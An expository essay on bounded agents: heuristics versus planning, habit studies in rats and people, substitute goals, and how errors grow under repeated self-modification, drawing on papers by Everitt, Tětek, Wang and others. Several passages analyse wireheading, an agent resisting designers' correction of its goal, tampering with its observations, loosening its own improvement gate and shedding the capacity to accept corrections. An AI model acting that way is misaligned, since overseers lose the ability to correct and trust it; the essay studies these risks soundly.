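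### Why average accuracy misleads

Jones's explanation also suggests that a compiled procedure will go wrong on rare cases. Training improves an agent's average performance, so it concentrates on common cases. A rare case has little effect on the average and may not appear in the training data.

Suppose the courier builds a rule from 1,000 past deliveries, and the ring road floods once in every 2,000. The record has a 61% chance of containing no flood. If so, the rule will send the courier into the next flood, which will destroy a van worth 3,000. This error lowers the rule's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, but the average loss is 3,000 / 2,000 = 1.5 per delivery, more than the 0.9 by which the rule beats the planner. Testing the rule on another 1,000 deliveries would also have a 61% chance of missing the problem.

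Rare cases can suffer even when the agent knows about them and compiles its knowledge as well as possible. Icard describes a model by Lai and Gershman in which an agent pays for every bit of information that its actions carry about its situation. The best policy maximises

U − I(A; S) / β.

U is the expected utility, and I(A; S), the mutual information, measures how closely the action depends on the situation. The higher β is, the smaller the penalty on information. Suppose the ring road is usually better by 2 units of utility, the river road is better by 2 in unusual conditions, β is 1, and information is measured in nats. If the unusual conditions make up less than about 12% of deliveries, the best policy is to take the ring road every time. If they occur once in 1,000 deliveries, the best policy responds to them only if the river road is then better by at least about 6.8. So it can be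 rational to ignore rare cases, but only when doing so doesn't lose too much utility in those cases.

The chess network shows how gaps in training data can carry over into a compiled procedure. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves away it is. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning, so the network couldn't learn that mate in three is quicker than mate in five. In winning positions it sometimes switched between plans, and risked a draw or even a loss. They dealt with this by bringing search back. If the network and Stockfish both gave all of the network's top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

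Opponents can also make rare errors more common. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than people do. They also suggest that people resign lost games that programs play on, and that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The evidence for tactical mistakes comes from one chess master's informal analysis.

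Some networks handle unusual positions well. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network from the Leela project that found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. The paper's few chosen examples don't show how often the network would succeed.

Deliberation can miss rare dangers too. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where one of a revolver's six chambers holds a bullet. A player who imagines a single outcome before pulling the trigger has a five-in-six chance of not considering the bullet. If the player imagines three outcomes, the chance is still 58%. Vul and colleagues suggest sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. The courier could do the same by adding simulated floods to its record when it compiles a rule, though this only works for dangers it can foresee.

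### When a heuristic does as well or better

A heuristic loses little accuracy when the options are nearly equal or when one is clearly better. In the two-route problem, unlimited sampling beats a single sample by 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75, by about 1 point when p is 0.99, and not at all when p is 0.5. Vul and colleagues compare the last case to a fair coin, whose next flip is no easier to predict after many earlier flips.

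More thinking also helps less when the agent's model of the world is wrong, because the agent is then working out the consequences of a mistaken model. If the driver's traffic model is useless on 30% of trips, the average advantage of unlimited sampling over one sample falls from 8.3 percentage points to 5.8. The traffic may also change while the driver thinks, making the answer out of date.

With little data, a heuristic can be more accurate than deliberation even if computing is free. Suppose the courier wants to estimate the average time for a new route, which is actually 33 minutes. A simple rule predicts 30 minutes for every route, so its squared error is 3² = 9. The planner uses the average of the n trips it has made on the route. Single trips vary with a standard deviation of 12 minutes, so the planner's expected squared error is 12²/n = 144/n. After four trips, this is 36, four times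 the rule's error. The rule is more accurate until the courier has made 16 trips.

Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) studied how quickly simple heuristics learn on 63 real-world data sets. The heuristics included choosing by a single piece of information, considering several pieces in order, and giving all of them equal weight. A few training examples were enough for substantial progress. This supports using heuristics when data is scarce, though it doesn't by itself show that they beat deliberation.

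In the route example, the planner does worse because it gives too much weight to only four trips. A planner that gave them a weight of 20% and the rule's 30 minutes 80% would have an expected squared error of 7.2, lower than either method alone. Choosing those weights, however, requires knowing roughly how far a typical route differs from 30 minutes. A courier new to the city doesn't know that yet, and may do better to follow the rule until it does.

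## How shortcuts lose track of the goal

A heuristic can fail in two ways. It can serve the right goal badly, as the courier's rule does when it picks the slower road on a hard delivery. It can also keep producing a result that no longer serves the goal, as the rule does if customers stop caring about travel time and start caring about fuel. Checking how often the rule picks the faster road would reveal the first failure but not the second, because the rule would still pick that road 85% of the time.

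The second failure can do more damage. Suppose the rule picks the road that uses less fuel on only 40% of deliveries. Each delivery is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9, compared with 7.5 for a planner that uses the new goal. The rule used to be worth 0.9 more per delivery than the planner and is now worth 3.6 less. If the courier doesn't notice the change, its losses will cancel its earlier gains once a fifth of its deliveries have come after the change.

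The planner avoids the second failure because it consults the goal at every decision, whereas the rule holds only what the goal recommended when the courier made it. (A planner with an out-of-date record of the goal will go wrong too, but correcting that one record corrects all its later decisions.)

### Rats that work for food they no longer want

Psychologists can find out which kind of procedure controls an animal's behaviour by changing the value of a reward. Their method, outcome devaluation, has three stages:

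1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no food arrives.

No food arrives in the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing now brings. If it presses less, it must be combining two things it already knows: that the lever produces the food and that the food has become unpleasant.

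In 1982 the psychologist C. D. Adams reported that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the food had become aversive, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food.

A later experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, separates the two failures. The rats had learned to press one lever at one signal and another lever at a second signal. After injections that caused nausea, one group ate far fewer pellets than a group injected with harmless salt solution. In the test without food, both groups still chose the correct lever for each signal and pressed equally often. The sick group had therefore kept its skill even though it no longer had the goal of getting the food. When pellets began to arrive again, the sick group pressed less than the other, which confirms that it disliked the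 food.

Brain damage can prevent this loss of sensitivity or bring it on early. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments on rats with a damaged dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. These rats remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, whereas rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive even after moderate training. This suggests that the brain has two systems for choosing actions and that either can take over from the other.

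Animals can stay sensitive to the value of a reward even after long training. Rats that can choose between two actions with different rewards tend to do so. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just had their fill of it, though some rats became less sensitive over time and others more. Each reward required a certain number of presses on average, so faster pressing brought more alcohol. Behaviour trained on such schedules tends to stay sensitive to its outcome.

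### The mixed record in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues published what seemed to be the first human version of Adams's result. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who had trained for three days did not cut back as much.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce habits by extra training, all unsuccessful. In one, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks by pressing foot pedals, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes. The students who had practised more were no more likely to go on pressing the pedal that they no longer needed.

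Two of the five attempts copied the snack experiment closely, with 64 and 51 participants. In the larger one, people who trained for one day made about 1,900 presses on average, and people who trained for three days made about 8,600. Both groups cut back on the unwanted snack by similar amounts. In both attempts, there was moderate statistical evidence that training time made no difference. People still pressed for the unwanted snack to some extent, but longer training did not increase this.

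Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, ranging from 18 to 254. People may instead form habits early but override them whenever they are paying attention, as they probably are in a laboratory. If so, an experiment would have to distract them to reveal the habit.

A more recent experiment did succeed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the training from the laboratory to a game on people's phones, and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But repetition is not the whole explanation, because the most engaged players, who had the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay sensitive.

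Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that people who keep responding after a reward is devalued may still be acting on their goals if the experimenter hasn't fully removed the reward's value. Another test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test didn't reveal habits in people either. The rat experiments are good evidence that a well-practised procedure can persist after its goal is gone, but how much practice this takes in people, and how common it is, remains unsettled.

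### Why an animal would stop consulting its goal

Daw and colleagues explain the rats' behaviour with two methods from reinforcement learning. One plans by searching a tree of possible actions and their consequences. The other stores a single number for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward that will eventually follow. Making the food aversive immediately changes the planner's calculation but leaves the stored numbers unchanged.

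In the model, each method also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the animal relies on the method whose estimates are less uncertain. The planner learns faster because each new experience improves its knowledge of the whole task. But it can't search every branch, so each further step of search adds some error. The stored values are unreliable at first and improve with practice, but they never become fully reliable because the animal allows for the chance that the task has changed.

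Suppose each step of search adds 0.01 to the variance of the planner's estimate, and the stored value has a variance of 0.015 + 1/n after n rewards. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so the planner's variance is 0.02, and the stored value becomes more certain after 200 rewards. Reaching into the tray is one step away, so the planner's variance is 0.01. The stored value's variance never falls that low, so the planner always stays in control. This matches a finding, which Daw and colleagues consider less well supported, that rats go on adjusting the last action before the reward even after long training.

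The model gives a reason for having two systems, but using them doesn't reduce computation. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray object in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) that both of Daw's systems keep computing however long the animal has trained, so its reactions should never get faster. But rats do speed up with experience. At a fork in a maze, an inexperienced rat pauses and looks from one path to the other, and it does this less often as it learns.

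Keramati and colleagues propose that an animal deliberates only when better information is worth more than the delay. Let Q₁ be the highest stored value and Q₂ the second highest. The gain from learning that action a is really worth x is

- Q₂ − x, if a is the action that now looks best and x is below Q₂;
- x − Q₁, if a is any other action and x is above Q₁;
- 0 otherwise.

Averaging this gain over the values that x might have gives the value of perfect information about the action, VPI(a). The animal deliberates about action a if

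VPI(a) > R · τ,

where τ is the time that deliberation takes and R is the average reward the animal has been earning per unit of time. The right side is the opportunity cost of stopping to think.

Suppose a rat's stored values are 0.6 for pressing the lever and 0.4 for going straight to the tray. If the tray's true value is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8, learning which it is would raise the rat's expected reward by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. If thinking takes two seconds and the rat earns 0.02 a second, it gives up 0.04 by thinking. That is less than 0.1, so the rat should think. After long practice, the stored values might be 0.9 and 0.1, with the tray's true value either 0 or 0.2. The rat would press the lever in either case, so it would gain nothing by learning the tray's true value.

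The researchers simulated Adams's experiment with 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated animals were still deliberating, and as soon as the food became aversive they chose the lever no more often than the alternative. After 240 trials, they had long since stopped deliberating, and they kept pressing the lever until later in the test, when the lack of food had lowered both the reward they stood to miss by taking time to think and the stored value of pressing.

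The delay exposes a general weakness in deciding when to deliberate. The animal calculates the value of information entirely from its stored values, which don't change when the food becomes aversive. It therefore estimates that deliberating is worthless just when deliberating would help most. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the same thing would happen to a person who was merely told that the outcome had changed.

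The courier has the same problem if it uses its planner only on hard deliveries. Its difficulty check estimates how likely the rule is to pick the faster road, so when customers start caring about fuel instead of speed, the courier will plan for fuel on the hard deliveries but still follow the old rule on the easy three quarters.

Both models reproduce the main results in rats, but neither is firmly supported in people. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that measured how far people relied on stored values in a separate task. This measure did not predict who would ignore devaluation in either study, but people who planned more in that task adjusted better to devaluation. Insensitivity to devaluation may therefore reflect weak planning more than strong habits. The models also differ on whether a choice between two actions becomes habitual when their rewards clearly differ in value. Keramati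 and colleagues expect that it will, because the better action is obvious, and they interpret Daw's model as predicting that it will not.

### When a different goal works better

In the cases so far, agents lost track of the goal as a side effect of saving computation. A designer may also deliberately give an agent a different goal because the agent is too limited to pursue the real one well. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with a simulated bird that searches for worms.

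The bird lives on a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it can't remember which corridors it has just searched.

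Sorg and colleagues gave the bird an internal reward with two parts:

internal reward = β₁ · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of time steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards it for doing things it hasn't done recently. They tried many pairs of weights in simulation and kept the pair that led to the most worms. The table converts their results into worms per 100,000 steps.

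| Bird | Weight on eating, β₁ | Weight on novelty, β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Has the designer's goal | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Has the best internal reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 7,450 |
| Can track which corridors it has searched | – | – | 11,530 |

The bird given the designer's own goal ate almost nothing. It planned with a model that couldn't predict where the food would be, and it did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The bird that mostly sought novelty kept moving through the corridors and found about 65% as many worms as the bird that could keep track of its search.

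How much a substitute goal helps depends on the agent's limits. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. A different internal reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a substitute goal.

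These results don't count the computation used to find the weights. They also depend on the designer, who kept the original goal and used it to score every candidate. The bird could not tell whether touring the corridors still served anyone's purpose, so it would keep touring them even if the designer stopped wanting worms eaten.

Penalising an agent for computing can also pull it away from its task. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers agents whose goal includes a penalty for thinking, which should make them settle sooner for a good enough plan. But carrying out a plan also takes computing, so the penalty favours plans that are simple to execute. An agent might also escape the penalty by handing its thinking to another machine. The post presents these arguments as rough and exploratory.

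### Trimming the utility function

An agent may also have a reason to shorten its goal. Omohundro describes the utility function as an agent's most precious component, but he allows an exception for an agent with so few resources that storing the function uses a significant share of them. Such an agent might delete or summarise the parts that concern rare circumstances.

Suppose the courier's goal includes detailed instructions for emergencies, when some parcels matter far more than others. An emergency affects one delivery in 10,000, and following the full instructions then adds 100 to the delivery's value, so they are worth an average of 0.01 per delivery. If the memory they occupy is worth 0.02 per delivery, the courier does better to delete them. A summary, such as "deliver medicine first", might provide 80% of the benefit while using memory worth 0.005 per delivery. It would add a net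 0.008 − 0.005 = 0.003 per delivery, making it better than either keeping the full instructions or deleting them entirely.

If emergencies then become ten times as common, the full instructions would be worth 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 per delivery and the summary 0.075. The courier with the summary loses only 0.005 per delivery, but the courier that deleted the instructions loses 0.08 and cannot notice, because all parcels count equally under its remaining goal. An agent that makes an ordinary error in a rare case would still recognise the error if it looked back.

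### Whether this contradicts goal preservation

Omohundro also argues that rational agents will usually protect their goals from change. If a chess robot came to value checkers as well, it would play less chess. That is a loss by the standard of its present goal, so the robot will resist the change. The bird and the trimmed utility function look like exceptions.

But the chess robot and the poor courier reason the same way. Each chooses the future that best serves its present goal. For the courier, that means adopting a shorter goal, because the memory it frees is worth more than the instructions it loses. An agent that judges changes by its present goal will keep that goal intact only if it can store and pursue it effectively without giving up anything else. A bounded agent may not meet that condition. An agent with unlimited computing power does, and a theorem shows that such agents preserve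 their goals.

So limited agents can rationally change their goals, but the argument for doing so is narrow. Omohundro's exception applies only when storing the goal takes up a significant share of the agent's resources, and a compact goal needs very little memory. In the bird example, someone found the substitute goal by running thousands of trials and counting the worms. An agent choosing its own new goal would have to predict accurately how it would behave under that goal, and an agent limited enough to need a substitute may not be able to do this well.

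The agent could also take a safer approach and use the new goal for everyday decisions while keeping the original for reviewing them. The bird could seek novelty while a separate process counted worms. The agent would get most of the benefit of a substitute goal and could still discover that the substitute had stopped working.

### Checking against the full goal

Reviews take resources, so the agent has to decide how often to hold them. Suppose the courier reviews its rule by running the planner, with the full current goal, on ten typical deliveries. Each review uses resources worth 20. Customers change what they want about once in 1,000 deliveries. After each change, the old rule is worth 3.9 per delivery, while a new one would be worth 8.4, so the courier loses 4.5 on every delivery until the next review.

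If the courier checks after every k deliveries, a change goes unnoticed for about k/2 deliveries on average. The total loss per delivery is then about

20/k + (1/1,000) · 4.5 · k/2.

This is lowest, at 0.42, when k is about 94. Making a new rule after each change takes another 50, or 0.05 per delivery. The rule's advantage over constant planning falls from 0.9 to about 0.43, so the rule is still better. If customers changed their minds once in 100 deliveries, even the best schedule of checks would lose about 1.34 per delivery, so the courier should plan every time.

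A safeguard that takes less computation is to store a note with each rule naming the goal it was meant to serve. The courier can quickly compare the note with its current goal and stop using the rule if they differ. This works for changes to the goal that someone states explicitly. It won't detect a change in the traffic or a rule that never served the goal, so the courier can run full checks less often but still needs them.

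The courier could also wait for its results to get worse. The rats that pressed less once the pellets arrived were in effect doing this, as were Keramati's simulated animals when their rewards stopped. Waiting takes no extra computation, but the agent has to suffer some bad outcomes first, and it must be measuring the right thing. A courier that records only its delivery times wouldn't notice a problem if its customers started to care about fuel use instead of speed.

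Each of these checks has to use the original goal as its standard. An agent that trims its utility function and then reviews its behaviour against the trimmed version will find nothing wrong. It can guard against this by moving the full version to slower storage that uses fewer resources, instead of deleting it, and retrieving it for reviews. In the emergency example, even this is worthwhile only if the storage and reviews together reduce value by less than 0.007 per delivery, the difference between the full instructions' benefit of 0.01 and the summary's net value.

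## How small errors grow over repeated self-modification

A courier that reviews its rule against the original goal can still make a slightly wrong choice about what to install next. The new version then makes the next choice, which may also be slightly wrong. Whether the agent stays close to its original goal through hundreds of such changes depends on how it judges its own future versions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) answers this question for agents that make no errors.

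### When self-modification is harmless

In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. A policy is a complete procedure for making both choices, given everything that has happened so far. The agent can keep its policy or switch to any other policy it has a name for, such as any computer program. It can also replace its utility function, which changes its later policy indirectly. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later utility by a factor of γ per step. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

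Everitt and colleagues compare three ways for the agent to put a value on its future.

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one or its later ones | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Has no preference between changes, so may damage itself |
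| Realistic | Its present one | The ones it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can set its utility function to 1 in every situation. A hedonistic program will do this, because it will then score every future as perfect. An ignorant program predicts that it will keep playing well whatever utility function it installs, so it may or may not use the command. A realistic program predicts that it would stop trying to win. It gives that future a low score under its present utility function, so it does not use the command.

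The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. Suppose an agent that chooses perfectly is considering a next policy that would choose badly after some observation. Every observation in the model has some chance of occurring, so installing that policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, and the agent will reject it. The next policy must therefore also choose perfectly in every situation the agent can reach, and the same argument applies to the policy after that.

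So self-modification is harmless to the original goal if and only if the agent foresees its effects and judges the future by its current utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports the state of the board, since that changes what the program observes but not its utility function.

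### An agent that is nearly rational

A bounded agent can't choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore study an agent whose choices fall short of the best by a limited amount. They call it an ε-optimizer. In a situation h, its chosen action must satisfy

Q(h, chosen action) ≥ [ max Q(h, a) over all actions a ] − ε,

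where Q is the expected total of discounted utility from that point on. An agent that economises on computation is likely to be an ε-optimizer at best, because it stops thinking when the remaining error is too small to be worth removing.

Suppose an agent is an ε-optimizer at the start and can modify itself in any way. By step t it is running some later version. Compared with the original version taking over at that point, the later version loses an expected value of at most

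min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ).

To prove this, let δ be the expected loss from step t onwards. At the start, the agent discounts value at step t by γ^(t−1), so this loss lowers its initial value by γ^(t−1) · δ. An ε-optimizer's initial value is within ε of the best possible, so γ^(t−1) · δ is at most ε, and δ is at most ε / γ^(t−1). The other term, 1/(1 − γ), is the most value the agent can lose.

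When ε is 0, the bound is 0 at every step, which is the result for perfect agents. The table uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so the most the agent can lose is 100.

| Step | Largest possible expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 301 | 0.20 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11.4 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

The bound doubles about every 69 steps because the agent discounts a loss that begins at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that tolerates a shortfall ε of 0.01 can accept a next version with a shortfall of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. That version can accept a slightly larger shortfall in the one after it, and so on. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 delays the step at which the bound reaches its maximum by only about 229 steps. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the bound reaches its maximum at step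 67.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of this bound. In their example, with the figures from the table, an agent installs a new version at every step. The first 917 versions act perfectly, and all later ones get a utility of 0. At the start, the agent discounts the eventual loss of 100 to 100 × 0.99^917, or about 0.0099, which is small enough to ignore. By step 850, the same failure will remove about half of the utility the agent could still get. An accurate agent would then install something better, but the version running at step 850 is no longer accurate.

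The bound also holds only on average. An agent could act perfectly until it makes an observation that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, then be useless forever. Its expected loss would still be within 0.01.

The growth in these figures comes from discounting. If the courier had a fixed number of deliveries ahead and didn't discount them, the same proof would limit the expected loss to ε at every step. So the result matters only to someone who cares about later steps more than the agent's discount factor implies. Tětek and colleagues think this is likely, because designers may use a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable. Ignoring the distant future is then another shortcut that can lead the agent to install versions of itself that perform badly later.

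Self-modifying agents differ less from unmodified ones than they seem to. Tětek and colleagues assume that an unmodified agent stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, but a fixed program could contain an instruction to stop working at step 918, and it would fail just as the self-modifying agent does. Self-modification adds a way for an agent that is accurate now to turn itself into one that isn't.

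### Perfect choice with imperfect knowledge

An agent may also choose perfectly but start with a mistaken goal, mistaken beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Tětek and colleagues show that its worst possible loss is then the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The agent never installs a version it judges worse, so later versions keep making the best choices for the same slightly wrong goal, beliefs or discount factor.

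These losses can still be large from the beginning. With the discount factor still at 0.99, an agent whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step might value two actions at 0.99 each when one is worth 1 and the other 0.98. If it always takes the worse one, it loses 0.02 a step, or 2 in total after discounting, which is the worst case for a goal error of this size.

An error of one percentage point in the agent's beliefs can do far more damage. Suppose one action is safe and another has a 2% chance of ending all future utility each time the agent takes it. An agent that wrongly believes both actions carry a 1% chance may choose the dangerous one every time and so lose about two thirds of the value it could have had. The general upper bound on the loss from an error of this size is 99.5 out of 100.

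The wrong discount factor can do as much harm. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives slightly more weight to its next 69 steps than to all the steps after them. It will therefore choose a plan that earns 1 per step for 69 steps and nothing afterwards over one that earns nothing for 69 steps and 1 per step from then on. If the right discount factor is 0.999, the plan it chooses is worth about 67 and the one it rejects is worth about 933.

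So a loss that doesn't grow can still be large, but when the error is stable, a test at the start can reveal how bad it will get. If an ε-optimizer begins with an error of 2, the same as the worst loss from the mistaken goal, the upper limit on its loss rises to 100 after about 390 steps, and an early test might not detect the coming failure.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Tětek and colleagues give an upper limit on the damage, but they say that not every such agent will do this badly. An agent approaches the limit only if it keeps erring in the same direction. If errors were random, some versions would be more accurate than their predecessors and could repair earlier mistakes. Tětek and colleagues suspect that many realistic models of error would still show exponential growth over long periods, but they haven't proved it.

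Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any change at any time. Most agents have fewer options, and the upper bound still holds for them, but they may be unable to get near it. An agent that knew it was unreliable might also be more reluctant to change itself. They leave that question open, and point out that the agent's reasoning about its own errors would contain errors too.

The model does not include correction from outside, which would make a great difference. For example, someone could restore the courier's original version after every 94 deliveries, the interval that suited its reviews against the full goal. If the original were still within 0.01 of the best choice each time, the bound would never exceed about 0.025.

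For agents that change themselves to save computation, the most important assumption is that utility doesn't depend on the modification itself. Two versions that take the same actions get the same utility, even if one uses a thousand times as much computation as the other. An agent in this model therefore has no reason to save computation, and the theorem doesn't show that doing so makes an agent deteriorate. But the discounting argument would still work if using computation reduced utility, as long as the agent could return to its original program without a utility penalty, which it couldn't do if it had erased part of that program.

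There is little evidence yet about how far real systems drift. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents received different written statements of values, which some agents could revise and others could not. The gap between the highest and lowest average scores was three times as large with fixed statements as with editable ones. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. This is a kind of drift, since the supplied values made less difference in the end, but it was towards doing the task and showed no sign of exponential decline. Each condition had only ten runs, and the scores measured performance, not fidelity to the original values.

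### Whether the agent can still learn

The courier has to learn from experience whether a new version is better. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that keeps changing how it learns can still rely on what it learns.

Whether a self-modifying courier can trust a rule that worked on past deliveries depends on how flexible its rules can become. The VC dimension of a family of rules measures this flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which some rule in the family gives all the right answers, whatever those answers are. Rules of the form "take the river road if traffic is above x" have a VC dimension of 1. If the courier can instead take the river road whenever a polynomial of degree up to 19 in the traffic level is positive, the dimension is 20. Some rule in that family will match the record of any 20 deliveries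 with different traffic levels, even if the right answers were random. A perfect record on those deliveries is then no evidence that the rule will work on the next one.

Learning theory guarantees that a learner choosing from a family of rules with limited flexibility will, given enough examples, very probably find one almost as good as the best in the family. The number of examples it needs doesn't depend on which situations are common. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the full set of rules it could reach has a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) below some fixed limit.

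Limiting the flexibility of each version separately doesn't limit the flexibility an agent gains by changing versions. An agent that holds exactly one rule at a time has no flexibility at any moment, but if it can switch to any other rule that fits the record better, it can match any record.

In one example, a learner raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves its utility on the available data. Each increase seems to be an improvement, but without a cap on the degree, the learner eventually becomes able to fit anything. A coding agent can follow the same pattern if it keeps adding templates, tools and planning steps until it passes the visible tests.

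To prevent this, they propose a rule called Two-Gate. The agent accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

- **Improvement:** on separate validation data, the new version's error rate is lower by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is the largest likely difference between a measured error rate and the true one, and τ is a margin the designer chooses.
- **Capacity:** the new version's rules all belong to a family with limited VC dimension, which the designer fixed before looking at the validation data.

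Suppose ε_V is 2 percentage points and τ is 1 point. A change must then lower the measured error rate by at least 5 points. The old version's true rate may be up to 2 points lower than measured and the new version's up to 2 points higher, so the real improvement is at least 1 point. If the courier starts with an error rate of 15% and the best rule in the family has one of 5%, it can make at most ten changes.

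Small errors don't build up under this rule, because the gain from each accepted change exceeds the uncertainty in measuring it. But the guarantee assumes that examples come independently from a fixed environment, so it would not hold if traffic patterns changed. It also fails if the agent can loosen the rule. Wang and colleagues admit that something must protect the gate and that whatever protects it needs protection in turn, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

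The cap also has a drawback. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), an agent with a fixed set of reachable changes will run into diminishing returns, and can escape them only if the set keeps expanding. An agent can expand the set by writing a new debugging tool during a task, even if its underlying language model never changes. It may therefore have to choose between open-ended improvement and a guarantee that its improvements are real.

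### Shrinking and growing

Wang and colleagues' main theorem shows the danger of letting an agent's family of reachable rules grow, but an agent that economises on computation often shrinks that family. If the courier replaces its planner with a few simple rules, it has fewer reachable rules and the learning guarantee still holds. However, the guarantee is only that the courier will get close to the best rule it still has. If both roads are slow and the courier can no longer consider a third, it will reliably learn to take the better of the two, which is still slow.

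An agent that shrinks its memory can lose the guarantee that it can learn. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that has to find a threshold, which could be any whole number. This problem has a VC dimension of only 1, and an ordinary computer can learn it. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't, because it can't store a different answer for every possible threshold. The proof requires an unlimited range of thresholds, though. If the courier only has to distinguish traffic levels from 0 to 100, 7 bits are enough to store the answer.

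Economising can also make an agent more flexible. A lookup table takes little computation to use, but the family of all tables over 16 yes-or-no observations has a VC dimension of 2^16, or 65,536. A courier filling in such a table from experience would need an enormous number of deliveries. The courier avoids this problem if its planner fills in the table using a model of the traffic. So it is safer to compile a large table from a planner than to learn one by trial and error.

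In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that an agent can remain competent while losing the ability to take in corrections. It might discard concepts that its current task doesn't need, or give less weight to feedback that lowers its utility. Later corrections then have little effect or change only one special case. They recommend a "plasticity reserve", spare learning capacity that the agent is not allowed to use for its ordinary work. Maintaining this reserve uses resources, so an agent that judged it only by present performance would tend to remove it.

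Their experiment weakly supports this argument. They trained a simple classifier either up to a set limit or well beyond it, then gave each version the same small correction. Accuracy before the correction was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The correction raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 and 0.44 percentage points, respectively, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment also kept the family of rules fixed, so it didn't test what happens when an agent discards part of what it can represent.

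### Testing each change

An agent can test every change and still get worse if its tests measure the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a program that must solve tasks within a time limit. Suppose the program can solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve one of the remaining slow ones, so every update passes an accurate test of the measured score. After ten updates, that score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 20 to 10.

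This example resembles an agent that economises on computation, since the time limit rewards speed. The updates were mistakes only if slow answers have some value. If they do, testing the program with a longer time limit will reveal the loss. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a similar condition from a position paper by Schaul, who argues that an agent learning in a closed system can master any skill if its feedback is informative and matches the real target, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity.

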